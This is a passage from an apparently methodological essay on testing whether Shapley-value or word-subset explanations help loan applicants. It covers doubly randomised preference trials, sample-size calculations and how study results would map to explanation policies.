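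Stumpf and colleagues say researchers should confirm that an explanation is technically correct before testing it on users. Otherwise a poor result could mean either that the type doesn't help or that the explanation was wrong. The safest model to use is a small set of written rules with four to six features, because a computer can try every combination of features to find the exact Shapley values and all the subsets. Some of the features should interact, since interactions are often what people find difficult.

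A neural network that selects some words and predicts from those alone may be a more realistic choice, but Camburu shows that its selection can mislead readers about which words it used. She describes a model that selects only "very" when a review contains "very good", and then returns a score of 1. The word "good" is essential, but the model's choice of "very" already encodes that information. Researchers can detect this by running the model on the selected words alone. In this example, the score drops from 1 to 0, so the selection was not sufficient.

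### Testing free choice

Comparing these groups shows which type of explanation helps people who cannot choose their own. Camburu recommended that users choose, and testing that requires a different kind of trial.

If researchers let everyone choose and those who pick Shapley values make better decisions, that type may have helped them, or people who are good with numbers may have been more likely to pick it. Medical studies have the same problem when patients choose their treatment. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* describes one common design in which patients with a preference get the treatment they want and only the rest are randomised. The groups may then differ in much more than their treatment. An ordinary randomised trial avoids this problem, but according to *Optimal allocation of participants* (2012) it can't estimate the effects of preferences.

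Rücker proposed a solution in 1989, now often called a doubly randomised preference trial. Researchers first randomise people either to choose a treatment or to have one assigned, then randomise the second group between the treatments. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, write the result for a person who receives treatment *i* and prefers treatment *j* as

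*Y = μ + τ_i + ν_j + π_ij + ε*.

Here *μ* is the overall average and *ε* is random variation. The treatment effect *τ* is what the treatment does on average. The selection effect *ν* is how people who prefer one treatment differ from those who prefer the other. The preference effect *π* depends on whether people get the treatment they prefer.

These invented figures show how this would work for explanations. Among the people who choose, 60% pick the subset and answer 74% of questions correctly, and 40% pick Shapley values and answer 76% correctly. People who are assigned a type answer 70% correctly with either one.

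People who choose always get the type they want, but the researchers can still work out how accurate people are with the type they didn't want. Because they randomised people to choose or not, about 60% of those assigned Shapley values would have preferred the subset. Accuracy was 76% for people who wanted Shapley values and averaged 70% for everyone assigned them. If *m* is the accuracy of those who would have preferred the subset, then 0.6 × *m* + 0.4 × 76% = 70%, so *m* is 66%. The same calculation gives 64% for people who got the subset but would have preferred Shapley values.

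| | Got the subset | Got Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose the subset | 74% | 66% |
| Would choose Shapley values | 64% | 76% |

On average, the two types of explanation score the same, and so do the two groups of people. But people who prefer the subset score 8 points higher with it, and the others score 12 points lower. Walter and colleagues define the preference effect as half the difference between these two figures (+8 and −12), which is 10 points. People who choose their type average 74.8%, which is 4.8 points higher than with either type as a default. Without a choice group, researchers would have concluded that the type doesn't matter.

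The calculation assumes that people do equally well with a type whether they chose it or were assigned it. If choosing makes people try harder, that will look like a benefit of getting the right type. To check, researchers could ask everyone in the assigned group beforehand which type they would prefer, then compare those who preferred the subset and happened to get it with people who chose it. However, people's stated preferences may differ from their true ones. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) criticises earlier trials with such surveys for ignoring this possibility, and proposes designs that reward truthful answers.

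Many people may have no preference. Walter and colleagues analysed a medical trial in which 69% of those who could choose had none. They recommend randomising such people between the treatments and analysing them as a separate group, because assuming that they behave like everyone else can bias the estimates. If many users had no preference between types of explanation, that would be a reason to have a good default.

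The trial also works poorly if nearly everyone prefers the same type. If 90% of people choose one type, the study needs about ten times as many participants to estimate the preference effect as it would with an even split, according to Walter and colleagues' simplest formula. Chahine and Aban (2024) report in *Likelihood based inferences for trials incorporating participant's treatment choice* that the standard formula underestimates how many participants such trials need when the outcome is simply right or wrong. Researchers should instead simulate the trial to work out how many they need.

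Chahine and Aban use data from a trial of two versions of a programme for older women with heart disease. The researchers randomised the women before contacting them and didn't tell them that the other group existed. An explanation study should do the same, because people who learn that others could choose may resent not getting a choice.

Medicine gives no strong reason to expect choice to help. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* reviewed trials in mental health. Of seven doubly randomised trials on depression, three found a benefit from choice and four found none. Three trials on anxiety also found none. But some of the trials were very small (one had 38 people and another had 40). Patients may also know more about which therapy suits them than applicants know about types of explanation.

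To make an informed choice, people should first read what each type of explanation shows and leaves out, and how well earlier participants did with it. They should choose before they see any explanation of their own case, so that they cannot pick the answer they like best. Researchers should then compare their results with those of people who got the best single type by default. The best type should be identified in the first study and tested on new people. If researchers pick the best of several groups and reuse the same data for the comparison, the default will probably look better than it is, because the winning group is likely to have been lucky.

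### How many people?

The figures in this part are new calculations, not results from a published study. Suppose the aim is to detect a difference between 75% and 70% accuracy. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250*.

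Recruiting 1,250 people per group for one decision each would be expensive. A study needs fewer people if each makes 20 decisions, but then the decisions are no longer independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 2,440, or 122 people in each group.

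| Aim | Independent decisions | People making 20 decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 75% against 70% | 1,250 per group | 122 per group |
| Detect a 5-point difference between uses in the gap between two types | 2,500 per type and use | 244 per type and use |
| Show that two types are within 5 points of each other | 1,440 per group | about 140 per group |

The second row is the test of whether the best type depends on the use. It needs twice as many people because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. If the subset leads by 5 points for contesting and trails by 5 for improving, the gap changes by 10 points, and detecting that change takes only a quarter as many people.

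With eight groups, two uses and 122 people in each combination, the first study needs 1,952 people. That is also enough for the second row if the researchers combine people who did and did not read the assumptions, which gives 244 people for each type and use. Finding out whether reading the assumptions changes which type suits which use would take more people, about 490 in each combination for a 5-point effect.

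The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. If it were 0.2, each group would need 300 people, so the pilot should estimate the correlation. The numbers are also for one main comparison, which the researchers specify in advance. To compare all three explanation conditions (Shapley values, subset, both) with each other at the same overall risk of a false positive, they would need about 160 people in each group.

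For each of the two uses, the choice trial needs at least another 122 choosers and 122 people given the default, or 488 people in all, to find out whether choosers do better by 5 points. Separating the preference effect from the other effects would usually take more people.

### Which result would support which policy?

Before the study starts, the researchers should state the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If that difference were 5 points, the main possibilities would be these.

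| Result | Policy it supports |
|---|---|
| Informed choosers beat people with the best default by at least 5 points | Let informed users choose |
| The best type differs between uses, and choosers do no better than people with the best type for their use | Set a default for each use |
| One type is best for both uses, and choosers do no better with a free choice | Set one default for everyone |
| All types are within 5 points of one another, and so are choosers and people with a default | Use whichever type is cheapest and easiest to check |

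In the second row, the study has to compare users who choose their explanation type with users who are given the best type for each use. Users who choose might do better than users given a single default only because they matched the type to the question, which the lender could do for them.

The last row requires positive evidence that the types help about equally. A small study that finds no significant difference doesn't provide this, because it could easily have missed a real one. If the interval for the difference runs from −2 to 9 points, for example, the study supports none of the four policies.

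Camburu's recommendation is about informed users, so only the groups who read the assumptions test it. If choice helps only those groups, a lender would gain nothing by offering a menu without stating the assumptions. If no type helps more than the explanations with random features, applicants may still have a legal right to an explanation, but the study would give no grounds for claiming that it improves their decisions.

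### Cost and stand-in participants

A study with about 2,400 people is large for this field, where many experiments have had fewer than 100. It need not be very expensive if the participants are members of the public. Paying each person £10 an hour for half an hour would cost about £12,000, before fees and staff. Researchers could also start with one use and drop it if the pilot shows that people do well unaided.

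A more serious objection is that people in an online study are not really applying for a loan. Stumpf and colleagues accept this compromise for a study of hiring software, in which online participants would play job applicants. They see it as a bigger problem for specialists such as hiring managers, who are harder to imitate. Their study would mostly ask people how fair and satisfactory the system seemed, which would not show whether an explanation had helped anyone. Participants in a loan study should instead earn a bonus that depends on their decisions, calculated with the same utility as the analysis. This gives them a reason to consider what they would lose if a challenge failed, though losing a bonus is much less serious than being refused a loan.

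Studies of professionals may not have enough participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues say a convincing test needs the real task, real data, real users and a sound statistical design, but only three analysts did the job they studied, so they randomised the transactions instead of the people. That works for comparing explainers, but each analyst sees every type, and three people are far too few to learn who benefits from choosing. Simulated participants, like those in the alignment audit, could help researchers find badly worded questions, but they cannot replace the analysts.

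A lender could run the most realistic test by randomising which type of explanation goes into its refusal letters, since the applicants would have good reason to take the decision seriously. The outcomes would be successful challenges and successful new applications within a year. Where the law requires an explanation, the study could not include a group that receives none, and every version would have to meet the legal standard. An outside body should run the analysis, because the lender may prefer the type that leads to the fewest challenges.
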